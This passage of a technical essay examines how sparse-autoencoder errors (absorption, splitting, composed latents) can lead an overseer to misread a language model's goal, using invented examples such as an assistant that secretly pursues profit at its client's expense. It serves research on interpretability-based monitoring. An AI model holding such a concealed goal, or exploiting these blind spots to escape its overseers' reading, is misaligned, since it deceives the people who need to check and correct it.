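| Slots (k) | Values per slot (n) | Latents for parts | Latents for combinations | Penalty with parts | Penalty with combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
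| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 10,000 | 4 | 2 |

Each extra slot lets one combination latent replace more separate latents, but greatly increases the number needed to cover every combination. Makelov and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 latents would cover every combination of the two names and their order in the sentences they study. One active latent would then describe any sentence, but none of their SAEs had nearly that many. A real dictionary will probably hold only the combinations common enough to be worth a latent. Wattenberg and Viégas similarly point out that "inspiring architecture" may be too rare in the data for an SAE to find, even if "inspiring" and "architecture" each occur often enough.

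Composition also works less well when the strengths of the parts vary. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, the "blue square" latent cannot match their proportions. Its best fit lowers the sum of the strengths from 1.5 to 1.06 but leaves a squared error of 0.125. Whether this lowers the total loss depends on the weight λ of the sparsity penalty. A wide dictionary can avoid the problem with extra latents for other proportions.

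### What toy models show about composition

In the blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Demian Till argues for composition using a thought experiment with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. Ideally the SAE would learn one latent per feature, but Till argues that it may instead learn one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, and leave out feature 3.

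Such an SAE needs an encoder that turns off the first two latents when both features are present. An exchange in the comments gives an example in which feature 1 is (0, 1) and feature 2 is (1, 0). The encoder rows are (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), with a bias of −1 on the last row. The first latent then fires for feature 1 alone, the second for feature 2 alone, and the third only for the pair.

Whether leaving out feature 3 lowers the SAE's loss depends on how often that feature occurs. Take some invented values: λ is 0.1, all strengths are 1, the directions are orthogonal, and features 1 and 2 occur together on 20 per cent of inputs. The combined latent then lowers the loss by 0.1 × (2 − 1.41) = 0.059 on each of those inputs, or about 0.012 averaged over all inputs. When feature 3 occurs and has no latent, the loss contains a squared error of 1 instead of a penalty of 0.1, a difference of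 0.9. The SAE is better off without feature 3 if it occurs on fewer than about 1.3 per cent of inputs, so only quite rare features risk being left out at this level of sparsity. A fourth latent would normally go to feature 3, although Till points out that the SAE might use it for a different mix of features 1 and 2.

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose. Their wider dictionaries had separate latents, one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra and another for "the" in complex analysis. Bricken and colleagues saw these as steps towards the true features. Till suspects instead that the true features are "the", "mathematical prose" and the individual topics, and that wider dictionaries have room for more combinations of them. If the combinations cover every context in which "the" occurs, the dictionary no longer needs a latent for "the" itself. One could test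 Till's interpretation by checking whether the direction for a combination is close to a sum of the directions for its parts.

Till did not train an SAE, but a commenter trained one on synthetic data with orthogonal features. The SAE learned none of the features individually. The commenter presented this only as proof that composition can happen.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data had two sets of two features, x1 and x2 in one set and y1 and y2 in the other. Every example contained one feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with x1 and x2 as opposite directions along one axis and y1 and y2 as opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations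 with a range of learning rates and sparsity penalties.

In the first version of the experiment, the two features in an example always had the same strength. Most of the SAEs' latents pointed along the diagonals between the axes, so they represented pairs such as x2 with y1. Of five SAEs trained with one choice of settings, only one had any latents for a true feature. In the second version, the strengths were independent, and the SAEs found the pairs even more cleanly. In the third version, three quarters of the examples contained just one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but many still did not. Neither the learning rate nor the penalty had a consistent effect.

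Readers objected in the comments that the SAE receives only points on a plane, with no information about the axes the experimenters had in mind. In the first version, all the points lie on the diagonals, so the diagonals are the natural description of the data and finding them is a success. Anders accepted this criticism of the first version and said its data did not have the features he had intended. He still thought that learning a different set of directions would be a problem in a language model. An interpreter who has separate features for "the" in contexts A, B and C may have no way to recover the general feature for "the".

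The objection is weaker for the second version. There the points fill a square, and the two coordinates are independent only along the original axes, so the data do identify those axes. If the network stores the features exactly as described, latents along the axes and latents along the diagonals both reconstruct every point perfectly, but the L1 penalty is lower for the diagonals. The average sum of strengths is about 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the axes. This supports the claim that sparsity can favour combinations over parts.

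The same calculation undermines the most surprising result. When three quarters of the examples contain a single feature, the average sum is about 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. The penalty then favours the true features, so an SAE that learns the diagonals has failed to minimise its loss. That failure comes from training rather than the objective, and it may be specific to such a tiny model.

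Anders and colleagues also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on similar decoder directions. It did not help, because the four diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the four axes. They call two sets of two features a special case because it has four parts and also four pairs. With n features in each set, a given feature occurs in one of every n examples and a given pair in only one of every n², and they expect SAEs to recover the parts as n grows. They leave open what happens when two particular features nearly always occur together, which is probably the more important case for language.

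### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues looked for composition in language models to learn whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of parts that cannot be broken down further. They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 33,000.

The first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the combined dictionary adds it twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it can only replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

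Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues instead compared the decoder direction of each latent in the larger dictionary with every decoder direction in the smaller one and took the highest cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if this similarity was below 0.7, because latents below that threshold tended to reduce the error when added and latents above it tended to increase it. For Gemma, they used a threshold of 0.4.

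By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 where this latent fires, while the larger dictionary's error rose only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller dictionary was missing some of the information about "make sure", not just representing it more coarsely.

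Leask and colleagues then turned each dictionary into the next larger one, from 768 latents up to 12,288. At each step they first added the novel latents, which lowered the error and raised the average number of active latents. They then replaced groups of similar latents with their counterparts from the larger dictionary. On average, this lowered the error further and reduced the number of active latents, as one would expect if the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer latents active at a time.

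In some of these groups, one latent from the smaller dictionary corresponded to several in the larger one, which is ordinary splitting. In others, one latent from the larger dictionary was similar to several in the smaller one. Composition would produce this pattern, which is also consistent with the merging that Bricken and colleagues had noticed.

The threshold for GPT-2 may make the number of novel latents too high by counting some composed latents as novel. A latent made of two orthogonal parts in equal measure has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each part, so it only just counts as a reconstruction latent. With three equal parts the similarity is 0.577, and the latent counts as novel even if the smaller dictionary contains all three. This is less of a problem with the lower threshold for Gemma, because a latent would need at least seven equal parts to fall below 0.4.

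### Breaking latents into meta-latents

The second method tests directly whether latents have parts. It uses a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 units, called meta-latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each latent with an average of four meta-latents.

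Many of the descriptions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

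To test the descriptions, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write labels for the latents and meta-latents. They gave it the labels of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's label out of five. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that the meta-latents carry information about what a latent means, but the test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers came from random latents, so knowing the general topic would often be enough. The model had also written each meta-latent's label from the labels of the latents that use it, possibly including the latent being tested.

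The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Latents in the large dictionary are therefore, to some extent, sums of latents in a small one.

The meta-SAE explained only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45 per cent or so could consist of further parts that 2,304 meta-latents were too few to capture. It could also be something specific to Einstein, in which case the latent is not just a combination of "scientist", "German" and "famous", and a dictionary with only those parts could not distinguish Einstein from another famous German physicist. Both explanations may be true, and the variance figure can't be used to tell them apart.

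The "Einstein" example is also weaker evidence for composition than "blue square" would be. Einstein was a scientist and a famous person, so "Einstein" is a child of both concepts, and a meta-SAE would decompose a child latent that had absorbed its parents in the same way. The same problem applies to rugby, which is a kind of sport. The meta-SAE shows that the decoder direction contains general concepts. An interpreter would also need to know when the latents for those concepts fire to tell whether the cause is absorption, composition or a model that places related things close together.

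Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of basic units, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg dispute the first claim. The experiments don't rule out their view, because the GPT-2 dictionaries all used the same sparsity penalty. The results show what happens as the dictionary grows, but not whether a weaker penalty would have stopped latents from combining. Leask and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. Their widest dictionary had under 100,000 latents, compared with 34 million in the widest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

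### Combinations that the model itself may use

Extra latents may also come from the model rather than the SAE, because a model could store one concept in several directions. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a network that represents an ordered pair of things as x + Ay, where the matrix A marks the second position. A concept with direction v then appears as v in the first position and as Av in the second. If A is random, the two directions are nearly at right angles, so an SAE will probably find both, giving 2m latents for m concepts. They call these duplicates "echo" features. In one of their examples, v stands for toxic language in the current word and Av for toxic language in the previous word. Both latents would be labelled "toxic", but the model might respond to them differently, so the direction that best predicts toxic output might not be the best one for preventing it. They stress that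 the argument is conjectural and idealised. If it holds, merging the two latents because they share a label would discard information the model uses.

A similar doubt applies to composed latents, since a "blue square" latent is a mistake only if the model itself represents "blue" and "square" separately. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, which they had not expected in a one-layer model. They explain that a model could represent "the" in a physics text with a compositional code, which has one direction for "the" and another for physics, or with a local code, which has a separate direction for the pair. Local codes are sparser, so the L1 penalty might make a compositional model look local, in which case a better training method might recover the parts.

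Bricken and colleagues nevertheless think that the model uses local codes to some extent, because having only separate directions for "the" and "physics" would limit what it can predict. Suppose the model should raise the score of "Lagrangian" by 4 after "the" in a physics text, but not after "the" in other texts or after other words in physics. If "the" and "physics" contribute separately to the score, each must contribute 0, so they cannot add up to 4. A direction for the combination solves this problem, and it would also let a model value profit only when the profit is the client's.

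The evidence from the split latents fits either account. The general latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". A model with a local code would make these predictions, but so would one that added a preference for nouns to a preference for words from machine learning. Telling the two apart would require measuring the effects of "the" and of the topic separately and checking whether their combined effect is larger than the sum. Stitching and meta-SAEs do not test this, because they compare decoder directions and reconstruction errors rather than what the model later does with a combination. The answer could also vary within a model, if one later component responds to "blue square" as a whole and another responds only to the "blue" in it.

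## What these errors do to the reading of a goal made of several concepts

All three errors can leave the reconstruction of the activations as good as before, but they change which latent carries which concept, and a reading of a goal depends on that. An overseer computes a latent's readout weight from its decoder direction and interprets the weight using the latent's name. If the direction doesn't match the concept the name refers to, the overseer infers the wrong goal.

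The examples below use invented concepts and numbers. Unless stated otherwise, the model values w·h, concept directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and a concept has strength 1 whenever it is present.

### Absorption can hide an exclusion

Let f1 be the direction for "animal" and f2 the direction for "dog". In a dictionary without absorption, the two latents have decoder directions f1 and f2. With full absorption, the "animal" latent keeps f1 but doesn't activate on dogs, and the "dog" latent's direction becomes f1 + f2. The readout weight of the "dog" latent is then w·f1 + w·f2 instead of w·f2.

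Suppose a model acts to protect all animals alike, so that w = f1. The "animal" and "dog" latents should have readout weights of 1 and 0. With absorption, both weights are 1, which looks like two goals, one for animals in general and another for dogs.

Suppose a model protects every animal except dogs, so that w = f1 − f2. The weights should be 1 and −1, but absorption turns them into 1 and 0. The negative weight was the only sign of the exclusion, so the model now appears to value animals whether or not they are dogs.

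| Goal | w | Weights of "animal" and "dog" without absorption | Weights with full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals alike | f1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| All animals, dogs counting double | f1 + f2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| All animals except dogs | f1 − f2 | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Only what is special to dogs | f2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The same pair of weights can stand for different goals. A weight of 1 on "animal" and 0 on "dog" means "all animals alike" in a dictionary without absorption, but "all animals except dogs" in one with it. An overseer who doesn't know whether absorption has occurred can't tell from these weights which goal the model has.

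The totals are still right, so someone who used the SAE only to predict the model's valuations would make no mistakes. On a text about a dog, the model that excludes dogs assigns a value of 1 − 1 = 0, and the dictionary with absorption also gives 0, because the "animal" latent doesn't fire and the "dog" latent has a weight of 0. The error is in the labels. If the first latent were labelled "animals other than dogs", weights of 1 and 0 would describe the exclusion correctly. But the usual labelling procedure starts from passages on which a latent fires, and passages about horses, cats and birds suggest the label "animal" without showing that the latent doesn't fire on dogs.

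Partial absorption makes the reading uncertain instead of simply wrong. If the "dog" latent has absorbed a share δ of the "animal" direction, its measured weight is w·f2 + δ(w·f1). Suppose the overseer measures 1 for "animal" and 0 for "dog" without knowing δ. The true weight of "dog" could then be anything from 0 to −1, so the goal might treat dogs like any other animal, exclude them completely, or fall anywhere in between.

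Many SAEs also force every decoder direction to have length 1. Under this constraint, the absorbing "dog" latent has a readout weight of 0.71 for the goal of protecting all animals, and fires at 1.41 instead of 1. Its contribution is still 1, but a list ordered by readout weight alone would understate that contribution. The latent for "short" in the first-letter experiment was a more extreme case.

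The same arithmetic applies to "profit" and its child "the client's profit". With absorption, an assistant that pursues profit for anyone has a weight of 1 on both latents, so it looks especially loyal to its client. An assistant that pursues all profit except its client's has a weight of 1 on "profit" and 0 on "the client's profit", which an overseer could easily mistake for a harmless general interest in profit.

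Real dictionaries have latents for some child concepts and not for others. If "dog" and "cat" have absorbing latents and "horse" doesn't, a goal of protecting all animals produces high weights for "animal", "dog" and "cat", and looks like a special concern for pets. The extra entries depend on which child concepts the dictionary covers. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries, so a wider dictionary could make a single goal look like a longer list of goals.

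An overseer who suspects absorption can check for it by removing part of a latent, as Chanin and colleagues did when they took the letter's direction out of the "short" latent. On a text about a dog, the overseer can remove the f1 part and the f2 part of the "dog" latent's contribution separately. Removing the f1 part lowers the value by 1 in both models. Removing the f2 part changes nothing in the model that protects all animals, so its goal covers dogs only as animals. In the model that excludes dogs, removing the f2 part raises the value by 1, which reveals the exclusion. But the check requires a trustworthy direction for "animal". To get one, the overseer would have to train a probe on labelled examples, and would do that only for concepts that already seemed relevant.

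### Splitting pushes a large component down the list

Suppose one component of a model's goal contributes 1.0 on average, and an unrelated component contributes 0.2. If training splits the larger component evenly over ten latents, a list of latents ranked by average contribution shows ten entries of 0.1, all below the 0.2 entry. If there were ten unrelated components of 0.2, a list of the ten largest entries would omit the largest component.

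This can happen in two ways, which call for different remedies. Each of the ten latents may fire on a different tenth of the inputs, or all ten may fire on the same inputs and each contribute a tenth of the direction.

| | One latent | Ten latents that divide the inputs | Ten latents that divide the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents active on one input | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Contribution of each active latent on that input | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
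| Average contribution of each latent over all inputs | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the ten latents divide the inputs among themselves, only the average over inputs is misleading. On any single input, one of them fires and contributes the full 1.0, so it ranks above the component that contributes 0.2. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) models splitting this way. Each replacement has the same decoder direction and firing strength as the original latent but fires on only one part of the inputs, so its readout weight is as large as the original's. An overseer who ranks latents input by input, or by readout weight, will still find the split component, though perhaps under ten narrow labels.

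Dividing the direction is worse for a reader because every latent looks unimportant on every input. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents from the model's weights alone, for example by calculating how a latent's decoder direction would affect attention in the next layer. By their formula, a latent that represents a vector x by itself receives the full score for x, while two latents that represent it as αx and (1 − α)x receive the fractions α and 1 − α of that score. Ten latents with equal shares would each receive a tenth of it.

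Liu and Deng offer the formula as a possible explanation for a difference between two models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with 16,384 latents, about 54 per cent were "query specialists", meaning that in at least one attention head they would direct more than 95 per cent of their attention to ten other latents. In an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 latents, about 10 per cent were. Liu and Deng did not measure how much of the difference was due to splitting, and they list other possible causes, such as the larger number of latents competing for attention.

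The formula also leaves out normalisation, which affects how well it explains their result. They rescale each decoder direction to a standard size before calculating its effect on attention. If the pieces were exact fractions of x, rescaling would undo the dilution, so the scores could fall only if the pieces pointed in different directions. The formula does apply to contributions to a goal, z_i(w·d_i), because a piece with a smaller share of the direction has either a lower strength z_i or a shorter decoder direction d_i.

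Training should favour dividing a feature's inputs among latents over dividing its direction. The L1 penalty does not discourage dividing the direction, because ten latents with unit-length directions that each fire at 0.1 have the same penalty as one latent at 1.0. But a top-k SAE would use ten of its k places where one would be enough. Dividing the inputs adds no L1 penalty and uses no extra places, since only one latent is active at a time. This argument is based on the training losses, and nobody has measured how often each kind of splitting affects a quantity like w·h.

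The obvious remedy is to group latents that point in similar directions and add up their contributions. Jin and colleagues cite earlier findings that split latents keep a high cosine similarity to their parent latents, which suggests this could work. Grouping latents by when they fire or by what they do to the output would fail. Suvorikova and colleagues compare latents by decoder direction, activation pattern and causal effect (measured by ablation). In their model of splitting, each of ten equal replacements has a decoder similarity of 1 to the original but an activation similarity of only √0.1, or about 0.32. No two replacements fire on the same input, so the activation similarity between any two is 0. Causal similarity compares effects on the same input, so it is also 0, even though all ten push the output in the same direction.

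Direction is also an imperfect guide, because many split latents have a component that the others don't share. Peng and colleagues derive a case in which the best dictionary has one latent for each pair of parent and child, and none that fires for the whole family. Each latent's decoder direction is the sum of the parent and child directions. A goal of protecting all animals would then appear as a weight of 1 on "dog", "cat", "horse" and every other species in the dictionary, with no entry for "animal". Any two of these latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the threshold of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used to match latents between GPT-2 dictionaries would leave them all separate.

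*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses punctuation as an example of the same problem. A latent for punctuation marks may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, even though the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour. To read a goal split in this way, an overseer would have to notice that the species latents have equal weights and infer the category from them. Equal weights on ten species suggest a concern for animals, but they would also fit a concern for only those ten species.

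A second dictionary could help detect both splitting and absorption. Suvorikova and colleagues measure each latent's energy, the average square of its strength, and find the most efficient way to redistribute the energy of one dictionary over the latents of another. When a latent has split, its energy goes to its replacements in proportion to their own energy. When one latent has absorbed part of another, the energy of the absorbed part goes to the absorbing latent. For example, if a fifth of all mentions of animals concern dogs, a fifth of the energy of an intact "animal" latent would go to the absorbing "dog" latent. These results hold for a few latents considered in isolation, but in a full dictionary all the latents compete for the same energy. The method also needs one dictionary in which the "animal" latent is intact, and an overseer may not know which dictionary that is.

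### A composed latent cannot distinguish two goals

A combined goal may attach value to its parts or only to their combination. Suppose one assistant has an additive goal, which gives 1 point for anything that involves the client and 1 point for any profit. Another has a joint goal, which gives 2 points when the profit is the client's and nothing otherwise. The two assistants would behave differently, since the additive goal also rewards profits at the client's expense. But on a text about the client's profit, both goals give a value of 2.

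If the dictionary has a composed latent for "client profit", ablating it removes both concepts, and the value falls by 2 under either goal. With separate latents, the overseer can remove one concept at a time. Ablating just one of them lowers the value by 1 under the additive goal but by 2 under the joint goal, where neither concept is worth anything without the other.

Separate latents are still not enough to state the joint goal. A list of single ablations would give 2 for "client" and 2 for "profit", and so would an additive goal that values each part at 2:

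| Goal | Value of the text | Ablate "client profit" | Ablate "client" | Ablate "profit" | Ablate "client" and "profit" together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 1 for each part | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint, 2 for the pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Additive, 2 for each part | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only the joint ablation distinguishes the last two goals. It removes 2 under the joint goal and 4 under the additive one. A list with one number per latent can't record this difference, so the overseer would also have to report the effects of pairs. With 300 active latents, there are 44,850 pairs.

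Composed latents can also distinguish the goals if the dictionary has enough of them. Suppose it has latents for the client's profit, the client's loss, a rival's profit and a rival's loss. The additive goal with 1 point for each part values these at 2, 1, 1 and 0, while the joint goal values them at 2, 0, 0 and 0. If the overseer adds the first and last values and subtracts the middle two, the result is 0 for the additive goal and 2 for the joint one. This comparison requires all four latents, and a dictionary may lack latents for the rarer combinations.

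The model may also have a separate direction for the client's profit, in which case a latent for the pair is the correct unit. An overseer who finds such a latent with a weight of 2 needs to know whether it represents this separate direction or the sum of the two parts. Removing the "client" direction from the latent lowers the value by 1 if the latent represents the sum and the goal is additive, but doesn't change the value if the latent represents a separate direction at right angles to both parts.

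### Do separately measured effects add up?

If the effects of latents were additive, an overseer would not need joint ablations. Researchers have tested whether the effects are additive for grammar, factual recall and similar behaviours, but apparently no published study has ablated the parts of a model's goal both separately and together.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) ran the most direct test in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They used three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including copying a name, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and recalling a fact. For each prompt, they selected the 16 most active latents and removed 384 random subsets of them. They kept the rest of the activation vector fixed, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. After each removal, they recorded a single number, such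 as the margin by which the model preferred the correct verb form.

They then used 256 of the subsets to estimate an individual effect for each latent, and tested how well the sum of these effects predicted the results for the other 128. Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the share of the variation in behaviour that the sum leaves unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add up perfectly, as they always would for a valuation of the form w·h.

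The joint goal is an example of a higher score. Its value is 2 when both "client" and "profit" are present and 0 for the other three subsets of the two latents, which gives a variance of 0.75. The best additive approximation starts from −0.5 and adds 1 for each concept, so it predicts −0.5 with neither concept, 0.5 with either one alone and 1.5 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.5, which leaves a variance of 0.25 unexplained, so the residual is 0.25/0.75, or one third. The fitted effects are the same as the additive goal's, so an overseer who looked only at them would mistake the joint goal for the additive one.

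At the late layers that Ma and colleagues used for their main comparison, individual effects left little unexplained, with a median residual of 1.5 to 8.2 per cent across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. At the earliest layers they sampled, the median residual was between 11 and 32 per cent. Effects at later layers have less remaining computation in which to interact, which probably explains part of the difference. The residual did not always fall at later layers. For name copying in Llama-3.1 8B, it rose from 20 per cent at layer 8 to 26 per cent at layer 27.

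Ma and colleagues also compared the latents with arbitrary directions. They rotated the 16 contributions into other directions that span the same space and have the same total. The original latents had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for verb agreement in Mistral-7B (2.2 against 12 per cent) and negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (6.5 against 6.6 per cent). This is evidence that the effects of SAE latents combine more simply than those of random directions.

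A low residual does not rule out a joint goal, however. Suppose that "client" and "profit" matter only together, as before, but that 14 other latents each have an independent effect of 1. These add 3.5 to the variance, bringing it to 4.25, while the unexplained part stays at 0.25. The residual falls from 33 per cent to 6 per cent, well within the range measured at the late layers. The residual averages over everything that affects the behaviour, but an overseer looking for a combined goal needs to know about one particular pair.

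The predicted direction of an effect can also be wrong even when the residual is small. Ma and colleagues summed the effects of individual latents to predict whether removing a group of them would raise or lower the measured quantity. The prediction was wrong for 4.5 to 13 per cent of the test subsets, depending on the model and behaviour. Adding an effect for each pair of latents reduced these errors in every setting and improved the ranking of subsets by their effect, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Pairwise effects therefore account for much of what individual effects miss, which suggests that an overseer could learn a good deal by ablating latents in pairs.

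The test covers only the 16 most active latents per prompt, and these need not be the most important ones, as the Kobe Bryant question showed. In the one model where the researchers varied the number of latents, the residual tended to rise as they included more. On the number-comparison task in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 4.6 per cent with six latents to 8.7 per cent with twenty.

An overseer also cannot use reconstruction error to judge whether effects will add up. In a comparison of six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, wrong predictions about direction were more likely for prompts with a high additivity residual, but not for prompts with poor reconstruction.

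Effects added up much less well in an experiment on steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model does. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 exam questions. The directions' individual effects left 64 per cent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39 per cent. The unexplained share ranged from 22 per cent in engineering to 92 per cent in chemistry.

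Steering differs from ablation in several ways that could explain the gap. It adds directions whether or not they are relevant to the text, and it changes many layers at once. Accuracy also jumps when an answer changes, while the ablation experiments measured quantities that vary smoothly. The size of the intervention also seems to matter, since removing half as much in the ablation experiments brought the effects closer to a simple sum in eight of nine settings. An overseer who tests a suspected goal by strongly amplifying several latents should therefore be less willing to add up the results than one who removes latents that are already active.

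### Do the latents for a concept stay on in a combination?

The other way to read a goal is to list the active latents. This works best if the list for a combination contains the lists for its parts, so that the latents seen with "profit" reappear with "the client's profit". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether this holds for nouns and adjectives in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should switch on some latents without switching off those for "shovel".

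They built 200 sequences, each of which started from a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and inserted up to five adjectives, one at a time. At each step they compared the latents active on the noun with those active on it in the original sentence. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the original latents had switched off, and the share grew as they added adjectives. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but they report similar trends for models with up to 27 billion parameters.

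In a toy model with known concepts, sufficiently wide SAEs avoided most of this loss, and the latents active for a combination of two concepts largely matched those active for the two concepts separately. A top-k SAE can't achieve a full match, because it always has the same number of active latents and has to switch one off to switch another on.

Absorption would produce this pattern if a latent for "yellow shovel" activated in place of the general one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because they found similar trends in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it. This supports their view but doesn't settle the question, because Grandien and colleagues found that in SAEs with modified training objectives, parent latents still weakened when their children were present. A weakened latent may fall below the threshold at which it counts as active.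 Composition could also contribute, since a latent for the pair would make the latents for its parts unnecessary.

Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the activations of preceding layers and found that up to about 60 per cent of the latents lost at a middle layer had fired in those earlier layers, usually on the noun itself. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80 per cent had encoder scores close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. So the activations had mostly stopped pointing towards these latents, without turning to point away from them. An overseer who reads only one layer could miss a concept that was visible a few layers earlier.

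The figure of 20 to 60 per cent counts all active latents equally. Some of them may respond to the word's position, for instance to a noun directly after "a", and would correctly switch off when an adjective comes between. The figure also doesn't measure how often the latent that an interpreter would label "shovel" was lost. The lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed on, so a larger share of them may be latents that an overseer wouldn't have relied on anyway.

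The finding is still a problem for one natural way of searching for a goal, in which an overseer records the latents that fire on texts about profit and then looks for the same set while the assistant works for a client. If a single adjective can switch off a fifth or more of a noun's latents, an incomplete match is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### Countries and relations that recombine

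Groups of latents have given more encouraging results. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups that represent a country, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". They wanted to see whether they could swap the groups independently and get the correct answer for the new combination.

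They ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts and collected the five most active latents at each token in every layer. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After dropping latents that fire on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a module. To change the model's answer, they set the latents in one module to zero and amplified those in another. For example, on a question about the capital of China, they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module and the capital module with the language module, and the model answered "English".

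They did this for three kinds of task. The figures are the shares of attempts that produced the intended answer:

| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of a word into Spanish, French or German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to a verb, such as its past tense or first letter | 48% | 23% | 19% |

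For countries, changing both worked about as often as expected if the two changes succeeded independently (0.96 × 0.93 = 0.89), so the modules hardly interfered with each other. The results for verbs were much worse. Changing the relation never worked for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense, though it worked 81 per cent of the time for the first letter.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, a version for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, covers only the country tasks, where the method works best. It adds that the later parts of a relation module tend to have more effect than earlier ones. Most country modules start in the first layer, while relation modules are concentrated in later layers, so reading a single layer could capture the country better than the relation, or the reverse.

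These results are consistent with the finding that individual effects fail to add up. "English" is not the sum of an effect of "Nigeria" and an effect of "language", because the model has to look up a fact that depends on both. The experiment shows that the parts can keep their roles when a researcher recombines them. An overseer would want the same from "client" and "profit", and the country results suggest that it is possible for some concepts.

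However, the researchers' choices gave the method some help. For the country tasks, Deng and colleagues chose the modules whose removal changed the model's predictions most compositionally, which favours modules that recombine well. They did test these modules on prompts worded differently. For translations and verbs, no single module was enough, so they merged several that seemed relevant.

The latents' descriptions were a poor guide to the modules. None of the modules from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose description mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland. Deng and colleagues conclude that keyword searches of the descriptions can't reliably find such modules. They found the Spain modules by using prompts they knew to be about Spain, and they could tell whether an intervention had worked because each country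 has a known capital, currency and language. An overseer trying to discover a goal does not know in advance which prompts involve it and, unless researchers planted the goal themselves, has no known answer to check the result against.

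## The view that larger dictionaries recover the true concepts

The misreadings in the "animal" and "profit" examples arise because a dictionary lacks a clean latent for the parent, the child or both. Peng and colleagues argue that a larger dictionary will have clean latents for both. In their theory, a language model's representations consist of a fixed set of atomic features, or atoms. A small dictionary recovers the most common atoms, and larger ones recover more, until "animal" and "dog" each have a latent. The theory requires the dictionary to have the right sparsity, and most of the disagreement is about that condition.

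### Why there might be only one efficient dictionary

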